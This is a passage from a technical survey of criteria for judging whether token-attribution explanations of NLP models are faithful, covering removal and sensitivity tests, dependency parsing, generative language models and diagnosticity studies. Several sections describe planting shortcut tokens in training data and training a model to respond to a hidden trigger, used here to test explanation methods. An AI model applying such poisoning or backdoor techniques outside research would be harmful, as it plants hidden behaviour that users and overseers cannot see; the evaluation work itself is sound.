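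Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing local and global explanations separately because they capture different aspects of the model. The rank correlation between comprehensiveness and sensitivity rises when the comparison is separated in this way, leaving out VaGrad and VaPGD. For the remaining six methods on BERT, it rises from 0.26 to 0.60 on SST-2, from 0.29 to 0.54 on Yelp and from 0.48 to 0.54 on AG News. On the BiLSTM, it rises from −0.74 to −0.43 on SST-2 and from −0.50 to 0.14 on both Yelp and AG News. The two gradient-length methods therefore account for much of the disagreement, as the linear model predicts, but not all of it. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover just six methods.

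### How many tokens the rationale contains

The rankings also depend on the size of the rationale. Yin and colleagues studied this with BERT on two groups of Yelp reviews, about 30 and 120 tokens long. They removed or perturbed 1 to 10 tokens in the short reviews and 2 to 80 in the long ones.

With few tokens, occlusion did best under both comprehensiveness and sensitivity. As the number of tokens grew, integrated gradients overtook it on comprehensiveness and VaPGD overtook it on sensitivity. Yin and colleagues conclude that these two methods are better at identifying larger sets of relevant tokens.

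The result for removal matches what Ancona and colleagues found when they deleted pixels. They also summed the attributions for random sets of features and compared each sum with the change in output when that set was removed. For occlusion, the two correlated perfectly for single features, by construction, but in every experiment the correlation fell steadily as the sets grew.

It is more surprising that occlusion beat VaPGD on sensitivity for small rationales. On a linear model, the tokens with the largest gradients are the best choice at every rationale size, so occlusion could not beat them. The result is further evidence that BERT is not linear, even over the distances that matter for sensitivity.

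The two criteria agreed on the best method for small rationales, so part of their disagreement in the main results comes from averaging over larger ones. The main results cover rationales from 10% of the text upward, which means 12 to 60 tokens in a Yelp review of average length. The average scores of integrated gradients and VaPGD on Yelp are therefore a poor guide for someone who shows users only the five most important words, and occlusion may be the better choice under either criterion. On SST-2, the same percentages mean about 2 to 10 tokens, so the averages are closer to what a user would see.

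The ranking of methods changed with size under both criteria, so a single average across sizes hides that change. The differences between the criteria don't make either one better.

### Replacing the important tokens one by one

Yin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that one metric reflects the relative importance of tokens better. For 50 SST-2 sentences and BERT, they took the four most important tokens and replaced them one at a time with random tokens from the rest of the sentence, starting with the least important of the four. If $S_0$ is the original set, $S_i$ the set after $i$ replacements and $M$ the metric, the progress after $i$ steps is

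$$f(i) = \frac{\lvert M(S_0) - M(S_i)\rvert}{\lvert M(S_0) - M(S_4)\rvert}$$

This rises from 0 to 1. Because the most important tokens go last, the steps should become larger and the curve should bend upwards. It did for sensitivity, but for comprehensiveness it was close to a straight line, as if the four tokens mattered about equally. Yin and colleagues say this contradicts the fact that the tokens contribute differently, and conclude that sensitivity preserves the importance ranking better.

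The comparison used LIME's top four tokens for comprehensiveness and VaPGD's for sensitivity, so the difference between the curves could come from the explanation methods rather than the metrics. It also assumed that the four tokens differ in importance. If LIME's top four mattered about equally, a straight line would be the right result.

The closed form for linear models reveals a more serious problem. Suppose all four tokens are equally important and have weight vectors of length 1, the random tokens have weight vectors of length 0.5, and the margin is 1. Suppose also that removing any of the four lowers the margin by the same amount, and that removing any random token lowers it by a smaller amount, which is the same for every random token.

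| Tokens replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that overturns the prediction | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| $f$ for sensitivity | 0 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |
| $f$ for the fall in the margin after removal | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sensitivity curve bends sharply upwards even though all four tokens are equally important. It bends because the smallest change is the margin divided by the square root of a sum, so each replacement has a larger effect when the sum is already small. The removal curve is a straight line, which correctly shows that the tokens are equally important. An upward bend is therefore not evidence that sensitivity detects differences in importance, at least where the linear formula is a good approximation.

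A fairer version of the experiment would use the same four tokens for both metrics and compare replacing them from least to most important with replacing them in the reverse order. The two curves should differ if the order of importance is real and the metric reflects it, but look the same if the bend comes only from the formula.

Perturbed inputs may also be unfamiliar, so the remaining argument for sensitivity, that removal produces unfamiliar texts, doesn't settle the matter. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this objection to several perturbation tests, including the one by Hsieh and colleagues. Neither the rationale-size analysis nor the replacement experiment gives a reason to trust sensitivity over comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Given the two-token model, we can expect the two criteria to often measure different things, even when both work perfectly.

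## Dependency parsing and generated text

For a classifier, a removal or sensitivity test measures what happens to a single label or its score. A parser returns a whole tree and a chatbot a whole passage, so researchers first have to decide which part of the output an attribution should explain. Removing words is also more of a problem than in classification because it can change the correct output, for example when a sentence loses its verb and its original parse is no longer correct.

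### Attaching a prepositional phrase

A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to another word, called its head. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the head of "with" is "saw", because the speaker used the telescope to see the cat. If we replace "a telescope" with "a tail", the head becomes "cat". Yin and colleagues used this ambiguity so that they could explain a single score, the log-probability of the link between the preposition and its head, instead of a whole tree. They treated the disambiguating noun, such as "telescope", as an approximate ground truth for the explanation, arguing that a parser must rely on it to choose the head.

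Yin and colleagues' parser was a simplified version of DeepBiaffine with a one-layer BiLSTM, and it found the correct head for 95.1% of words. They tested explanations on 100 ambiguous sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. The rationales contained 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens. They left out sufficiency because removing most of a sentence makes little sense for a parser. They also left out stability because there was little agreement on how to attack a model with structured output.

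| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.195** | 4.529 |
| Occlusion | 0.194 | 4.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.190 | 4.315 |
| PGDInp | 0.163 | 4.704 |
| VaPGD | 0.157 | **3.358** |
| VaGrad | 0.156 | 3.373 |
| Certify | 0.155 | 4.701 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.153 | 5.252 |
| GradInp | 0.152 | 5.257 |
| Random | 0.051 | 10.928 |

As in classification, LIME and occlusion do well on removal, and VaPGD and VaGrad do best on sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two criteria is 0.36 for the eight methods compared earlier, which exclude Certify. It rises to 0.83 without VaGrad and VaPGD, so these two methods account for most of the disagreement. The comprehensiveness ranking is uncertain because six of the nine methods score between 0.152 and 0.163 and the table has no error margins.

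The effects of removal are also small. If comprehensiveness is the fall in log-probability, a value of 0.195 means that the probability of the link fell to about 82% of its original value. The effects may be small partly because the removal was incomplete. The parser represents each token by a word embedding joined to an embedding of its part of speech, and Yin and colleagues changed only the word embedding. After they removed "telescope", the input still marked that position as a noun.

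VaGrad and VaPGD tended to rank the disambiguating noun near the top. This would support the sensitivity results if the parser were known to rely on that noun, but it can use other clues. The preposition "of", for example, usually attaches to the noun before it, as in "a cup of tea". Yin and colleagues observed that the methods also picked out the preposition and the preceding noun or verb. Replacing the noun in each sentence and checking whether the head changes would show where the parser depends on it.

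### Does leaving the tree intact make a test more faithful?

Yin and colleagues compared the parser's tree before and after each test, using rationales from four methods. The similarity was 0.79 to 0.82 after removal and 0.95 or 0.96 after perturbation, so they consider sensitivity the better metric for parsing. They argue that if the whole tree changes, it is hard to tell whether the score fell because important words were missing or because the parser's decision process had changed.

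The paper doesn't define similarity. If it is the share of words that keep their head, the sensitivity result is close to the highest value possible. Sentences in the dataset average 23.5 tokens, so changing only the preposition's head would give a similarity of 1 − 1/23.5, or 0.957. The attack searches for the smallest change that moves this one link and doesn't push the other links to change, so the higher similarity follows largely from the design of the test.

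Keeping the rest of the parse tree intact makes the result easier to interpret, because only the decision being explained changes, but it doesn't make the test more faithful. If the parser uses "saw" to place several words, removing "saw" ought to change several links. An attack can also leave the other links intact while moving "telescope" to a point in the embedding space that corresponds to no word, so an intact tree doesn't show that the input resembles the parser's training data. A real noun such as "tail" would be a better reference, since swapping it in can change the attachment while keeping the sentence natural.

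### One token or the whole answer

A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, at each step computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the answer so far. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out that each step is a classification, so any attribution method designed for classifiers can explain it. To explain a longer answer, researchers usually compute attributions for each of its tokens, discard the scores of earlier answer tokens, and add up each prompt token's scores.

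This can credit the wrong part of the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, and the model writes an intermediate result before its final answer. The intermediate result depends 90% on the first fact and 10% on the second. The final answer depends 80% on the intermediate result and 20% directly on the second fact. If we discard the intermediate result, the second fact gets all the credit for the final answer.

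Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes the credit back through the intermediate result. The first fact then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the second gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. In general, if $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s credit that goes directly to token $j$, the total credit is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40% with CAGE. But CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so the explanation leaves out words that counted against the answer. They say that passing negative scores along the chain would make the results unstable.

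Researchers explain different scores even for a single token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* explains the log-probability of the answer's first token, and a version for longer answers adds up the log-probabilities. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, explain the target token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. If the target token and its only rival both have a logit of 2, the target's probability is 0.5. A word that lowers the rival's logit to 0 raises the target's probability to 0.88 but leaves its logit unchanged, so an attribution of the logit gives that word no credit. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this kind of suppression.

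### Removal tests on prompts

One way to adapt a removal test is forced decoding, which keeps the original answer and measures how much less probable it becomes when part of the prompt is missing. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use regeneration because they want to explain commercial models that return only text. They score whole sentences of the prompt. With $x_S$ for the selected sentences, $y_T$ for the part of the answer to be explained and $F$ for a measure of how well a new answer retains it,

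$$\text{sufficiency} = F\bigl(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\bigr), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F\bigl(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\bigr)$$

Both formulas measure how much of the answer remains rather than how much the score falls, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. This is the reverse of the usual convention.

Forced decoding and regeneration can give different results for the same prompt. In the example with two facts, forced decoding keeps the intermediate result, so removing the first fact may hardly affect the probability of the final answer. Regeneration also captures influence that passes through the intermediate result. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so regeneration scores need a baseline, such as the similarity between two answers to the complete prompt.

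Removing whole sentences usually leaves a grammatical prompt, which should reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, but it doesn't make explanation methods agree. Rezaee and colleagues compared several methods on biographies that a model wrote from lists of facts. The sentence ranked highest by attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores in only 11.9% of cases. For LIME the figure was 76.1%, probably because their versions of LIME and leave-one-out both remove sentences and use forced decoding.

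### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) runs the model once and stores its internal values. It then passes the vector that represents the target token at the output backwards through a linear approximation of the network. In the attention layers, half the weight goes by default to the path that carries information between tokens, with the attention weights held fixed, and half goes to the paths that determine those weights. The result is a vector $t_i$ for each input token, and the token's importance is the dot product $e(x_i)^\top t_i$. LTP is therefore similar to GradInp, with $t_i$ in place of the gradient. For some nonlinear units, it uses the ratio of output to input as the slope, as DeepLIFT does with a zero baseline.

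Jantsch and colleagues evaluate it with "disruption" and "recovery", which they model on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Disruption is the correct next token's remaining probability after they set the embeddings of the most important tokens to zero, and recovery is its remaining probability when they keep only those tokens. They average both over different numbers of tokens and subtract disruption from recovery, so a higher score is better. The table shows this score for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on factual sentence completion (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb).

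| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| GradInp | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP leads on all three datasets, although averaged attention comes close on SQuAD. The plain gradient does no better than random on SQuAD and IMDb, like VaGrad in some BiLSTM classification results. A test that sets embeddings to zero suits methods that estimate the effect of doing so, such as LTP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The table can't show whether the gradient would do better on a sensitivity test, as it did in classification.

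Jantsch and colleagues recognise that zeroed embeddings may be out of distribution. They therefore compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces a component's internal values and measures the change in the output. For the 1,024 attention heads of the Llama model, LTP's scores had a linear correlation of 0.80 with the effects of patching. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect. The comparison is useful evidence about attention heads, but it doesn't test the scores for input tokens.

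### HETA

HETA combines three quantities for each input token:

$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,\bigl(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\bigr)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the target token. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves. $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

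The curvature term is meant to detect influence that the gradient misses. *HETA* illustrates the problem with the function $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0)$ at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 increases the output. But the curvature there is also zero, so $S_i$ would miss the influence too. The curvature term can help only where the function bends gradually.

HETA's reported advantage depends heavily on the removal test. On LongRA, a dataset that separates related words with distracting sentences, HETA's explanations of GPT-J scored 10.3 on a version of soft comprehensiveness adapted for generation, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.68 for ReAgent, another method for generative models. When the test deleted tokens outright, on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, integrated gradients 0.52 and ReAgent 0.57. GiLOT, which was not in the first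 comparison, scored 0.59. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.04, so HETA's lead over GiLOT could be noise.

Another of its tests uses 2,000 paragraphs that join part of a story to a scientific passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the importance given to the evidence in the scientific passage minus the importance given to the story. HETA's importance values can't be negative and are scaled to add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1. The published scores for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they can't follow the stated definition. The test is also weakened because a model asked where photosynthesis takes place may answer from its training and make little use of the passage.

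### Paraphrases and decoding settings

*HETA*'s "sensitivity" measures how much the explanation varies under random noise, not how easily the prediction changes. It depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would make the result look ten times better. Jantsch and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" to mean testing how LTP's own settings affect its performance. They vary the weight given to different paths through the network and choose equal weights as a compromise. Neither can replace the 2022 sensitivity test.

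*HETA* also includes a paraphrase test that resembles the stability criterion. The test converts sentences between the active and passive voice, matches the corresponding words, and calculates Spearman's correlation between the two importance rankings. HETA's correlation was 0.91 with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-3. Unlike Yin and colleagues' test, it doesn't search for the paraphrase that changes the explanation most, and its definition sets no limit on how much the model's score may change. Words such as "was" and "by" may have no counterpart in the active sentence. The high correlation shows consistency under one kind of rewording, but it isn't comparable with the stability scores from 2022.

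Another test varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks a token from its calculated probabilities. Across 54 combinations of settings, the evaluation scores for HETA changed by less than 1%, compared with 2.1% to 5.2% for the other methods. This is weak evidence about the stability of the explanations. If the prompt and target token stay the same, changing the decoding settings doesn't change the model's original log-probability or its gradient, so any effect must come from a different generated text or from the evaluation procedure. The test also measures average faithfulness scores, which could stay the same even if the individual explanations changed completely.

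### Applying the 2022 criteria to language models

The main evaluations of HETA and LTP use neither the smallest-perturbation test nor the search for contrast examples, so they don't show whether the 2022 rankings for sensitivity and stability hold for larger generative models.

The amount of computation required is one obstacle. If the binary search in the sensitivity test tries ten radii for each rationale size, testing a single explanation takes 5,000 gradient computations. The stability test requires a new explanation for every synonym its search tries. The sensitivity test also needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients, which commercial services usually don't provide.

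Researchers would also have to redefine what counts as a changed prediction. Suppose a model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.40 as the first token of its answer and "the" a probability of 0.38. A tiny perturbation could reverse their order and change the answer from "leaves" to "the leaves". The sensitivity test would count this as a changed prediction although the meaning is the same. The stability test could miss a real change, because the first token can keep nearly the same probability while the rest of the answer changes. Both tests would need a score for the meaning of the whole answer, and their results would depend on how well that score distinguishes equivalent answers from different ones.

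## How to test a faithfulness criterion and choose one

Researchers can test a faithfulness criterion on pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other. If the criterion often gives the less faithful explanation the better score, its scores on other pairs are hard to trust. Such pairs are hard to find without relying on another faithfulness criterion.

### Real explanations against random ones

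For one film-review sentence, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that LIME's explanation was the worst of four by sufficiency and the best of four by another removal criterion. To decide which criterion to trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a criterion $F$ as

$$D(F) = P\bigl(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v\bigr)$$

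Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that criterion $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Diagnosticity is the probability that $u \succ_F v$ given that $u \succ v$.

For $v$, they gave every token a random score between 0 and 1. For $u$, they used one of six explanations: LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, one using the length of the gradient vector and the other using the mean of its entries. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (SST, IMDB and AG News) and two models (BERT and a convolutional network, or CNN). The table gives averages over the datasets.

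| Criterion | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: correlation between importance and the model's score as tokens disappear one after another | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of deleting each token alone | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
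| Share of tokens to delete before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top token changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and require little computation. They mention the sensitivity and stability tests by Yin and colleagues but do not evaluate either one.

The criterion in the last row mostly produces ties. Deleting a single token rarely changes a prediction, so both explanations usually get a zero, and a tie counts as a failure. This is why the criterion scores 8.1%, when a coin toss would score 50%. The low score doesn't mean that it favours random explanations.

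The design's weak point is its assumption that the six methods are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ for each pair, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. But even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 allows an error of up to five points, and only about three points separate the top three criteria on BERT.

Some criteria also score better because of which methods were tested, as Ju and colleagues' logic trap 2 would predict. The correlation criterion in the fourth row compares importance with the quantity that leave-one-out calculates, so leave-one-out gets a perfect score by construction. Assuming each method supplied a sixth of the pairs, the criterion's success rate on BERT was only about 60% for the other five methods.

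Random explanations can even score better than real ones. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* gives an example from a model that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of tokens that the plain gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. The paper attributes this to the removal test, whereas Basu and Chakraborty blamed the explanations when they found real ones doing worse than random words. Diagnosticity always counts such a result against the criterion, although either the criterion or the explanations could be at fault in a given case.

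Random explanations would be too easy to beat on the stability test. In Yin and colleagues' results for BERT on SST-2, the random explainer scored far below every real method, so the test would probably have high diagnosticity even though a fixed left-to-right ranking gets a perfect score.

### Planted shortcuts

A stricter check needs a model whose important tokens are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts, which are rules that a model can learn from its training data but that fail elsewhere. Classifiers also learn shortcuts by accident. They cite work showing that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

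They planted three kinds of shortcut, using special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1.
- **Token in context:** the indicator counts only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both indicators are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They took texts from SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the shortcut. Adding these modified texts enlarged each dataset by 20%. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network, on the enlarged datasets.

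A test on new texts that all contained the shortcut showed that the models used it. They were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate. No other words in these texts could predict the label, so the planted tokens had to be the important ones. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models could still classify ordinary texts.

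Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear among a method's top-ranked tokens. They used the top one token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives their results for SST-2. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text, and integrated gradients used a mask or "unknown" symbol as the baseline.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
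|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaGrad | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GradInp | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

VaGrad found almost every planted token on BERT, but only about half on the LSTM when the shortcut had two tokens. GradInp did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A method that did well on a simple shortcut could also do badly on a harder one. On IMDB, GradInp's precision on the LSTM fell from 1.00 for the single-token shortcut to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut.

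On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as GradInp on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, however many steps it took. This may be because BERT normalises each token's embedding before passing it to the other layers, so halving an embedding has almost no effect on the output. If Bastings and colleagues used the embeddings that enter this step, the gradient would be nearly perpendicular to each embedding. GradInp's dot product would then be close to zero even for an important token, and moving towards a zero baseline would add no information.

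Bastings and colleagues tested explanation methods rather than criteria, so their study did not cover sensitivity or stability, but we can compare their results with the rankings Yin and colleagues obtained on SST-2. On BERT, the four methods in the table rank in the same order in Bastings and colleagues' results as under sensitivity, whereas VaGrad ranked third under comprehensiveness. On the recurrent network, VaGrad ranks last, as it did under comprehensiveness, but it ranked near the top under sensitivity. Neither criterion therefore predicts the results on both architectures. The comparison is indirect because the two studies trained different models and configured some methods differently.

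A direct test would be to score the planted tokens and an equal number of other tokens with each criterion, then count how often the planted set gets the better score. This would be a diagnosticity test in which the correct answer is known rather than assumed. It would still cover only unusually clean shortcuts, since a model rarely bases its whole decision on two tokens.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* uses planted cues to measure degrees of faithfulness. It trains an existing model to respond to a hidden trigger and saves the model at regular intervals. As the trigger gains influence, a faithful explanation should highlight more of it. In an image example, the trigger's effect on the model correlated with the share of the trigger that the explanation highlighted at 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

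### Models with edited knowledge

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests criteria for explanations that a language model writes in words, not for token scores. It does this by changing a fact that a model relies on, rather than by planting a cue in the training data.

The test starts with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and two edited versions of a model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good criterion should score this explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer". In the main experiments, the edits change the prompt, not the models' parameters.

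Zaman and Srivastava tested seven criteria on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and four tasks. They did not test sensitivity or stability. No criterion was significantly better than chance (0.50) on every task and model. The most reliable one was whether the model's answer stays the same when its written reasoning is reworded. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, but the difference was significant in only five.

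The results also varied a lot between models. Another criterion replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer's score changes. On the fact-checking questions, its diagnosticity was 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the criterion's diagnosticity for Qwen fell to 0.008, presumably because of ties like those in Chan and colleagues' study.

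These figures depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model found the supposedly faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. The edited models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task. The highest diagnosticity in the study, 0.94, comes from the analogy task, where the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are the least certain.

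The method could be adapted to token scores. If editing a fact in the prompt changes the answer, a faithful attribution should highlight the words that state that fact. Researchers could then test removal, sensitivity and stability criteria on attributions that highlight those words and on attributions that don't.

### Explanations of a model that has learned nothing

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. In one dataset, the tokens were punctuation marks in random order. The classifiers performed at chance level, as intended. Because no position or token type predicted the label, an unbiased explanation method should rank each position as most important about equally often.

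Kamp and colleagues measured bias in six attribution methods on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. For BERT on the punctuation data, the plain gradient scored 0.44 and the other five methods scored between 0.23 and 0.31. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Some methods also favoured particular tokens, such as full stops over commas.

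Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the bias. For BERT on the punctuation data, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six methods, and sufficiency was between −0.03 and 0.00. By the usual reading, every explanation has excellent sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two scores can't reveal biased explanations when a model has failed to learn its task. They suggest using the scores to check the model instead, since values near zero correctly indicate that it isn't relying on anything in the input.

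The experiment is less decisive as a test of the criteria because, if the output barely depends on the input, there may be no important token for any criterion to detect. The bias could also be partly accurate. A classifier that has learned nothing useful can still be slightly more sensitive to its first token, and the plain gradient would correctly reflect this.

Kamp and colleagues did not test sensitivity or stability, but both tests might give good scores to a method with this bias. If the gradient is largest at the first position, a small change there may be the easiest way to alter the prediction, which would give the gradient a good sensitivity score. A method that nearly always selects the first position would also look stable.

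The bias also appears in meaningful text. Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly. Each test text combined three sentences of the same class, and the researchers used all six possible orders. The most important sentence should therefore have appeared equally often in each position, but BERT's explanations picked the last sentence slightly too often.

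### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

All these checks assume that one of two explanations is simply more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega, argues that this is often undecided until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim. The rationale "tedious" might mean that the prediction depends on this word, or that this word is enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second. Both claims are about the model's behaviour, so requiring an explanation to describe that behaviour accurately doesn't determine which claim to test.

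Shanklin and colleagues write a criterion as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output being explained. The formula has three components:

- **Comparisons** ($\nu$) determine which altered inputs $x'$ to compare with the original. Each draw $\omega$ gives one of them.
- **Assessment** ($\ell$) determines which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour.
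- **Aggregation** ($\mathcal{A}$) combines the assessments into one number.

The version of comprehensiveness that averages over several rationale sizes fits this form. The comparisons are the texts with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens deleted. The assessment is the fall in the score, $s(x) - s(x')$, and the aggregation is the mean. For sufficiency, we keep the top tokens instead of deleting them and count a smaller fall as better.

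Shanklin and colleagues show that such choices can matter even when every calculation is exact. They construct a model with four input features and a score of 20 for the original input, then compare three explanations:

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
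| C | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. More accurate measurement can't settle the disagreement, so the explanation's use has to justify the choice of criterion. Yin and colleagues also advise choosing by purpose, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, doubts that any single metric is enough for all tasks and applications.

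### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to credit decisions. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors using Shapley values, and names the factors with the largest shares.

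The choice of reference applicant depends partly on the purpose of the notice, which is to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and to show applicants where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

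The purpose doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so short history and high credit use get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

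Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to have any effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice of ranking rule open, but their framework makes that choice explicit and shows what a lender would have to justify.

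### Why sensitivity and stability are missing

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria: infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and five others that also alter or restore parts of the input. They do not include sensitivity or stability. The closest to sensitivity is the "prediction gap on important features", which adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in the score, whereas the sensitivity test uses the most harmful change.

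Their first condition for a valid reconstruction is that the comparisons must not depend on any additional use of the model, which rules out an adversarial search such as PGD. In the appendices, they check this condition for each of the eight criteria but don't discuss sensitivity, stability or adversarial search.

The condition rules out the search, but it need not rule out the quantity that the search is meant to find. For a two-class classifier and a rationale of fixed size, the comparisons could be all changes to the rationale's embeddings up to some maximum size, chosen without using the model. The assessment of each change would be minus its size if it flips the prediction, and minus the maximum size if it doesn't. Taking the highest assessment as the aggregate gives minus the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction, which is the sensitivity score with its sign reversed.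 This seems to meet all of the paper's conditions, and PGD is then a practical way to approximate the result.

Stability is harder to fit into the framework because it requires a second explanation, for the altered text. Computing that explanation takes more information from the model than its scores on the two texts, and the paper's second condition allows only those scores. A more basic problem is that the framework evaluates a single explanation, while stability evaluates the method that produced it.

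### Invalid criteria and unsuitable ones

Ju and colleagues argue that some criteria are invalid as tests of faithfulness. But Shanklin and colleagues cite this work only for problems in evaluation procedures, and consider it a separate question whether a criterion measures the right thing for a given use.

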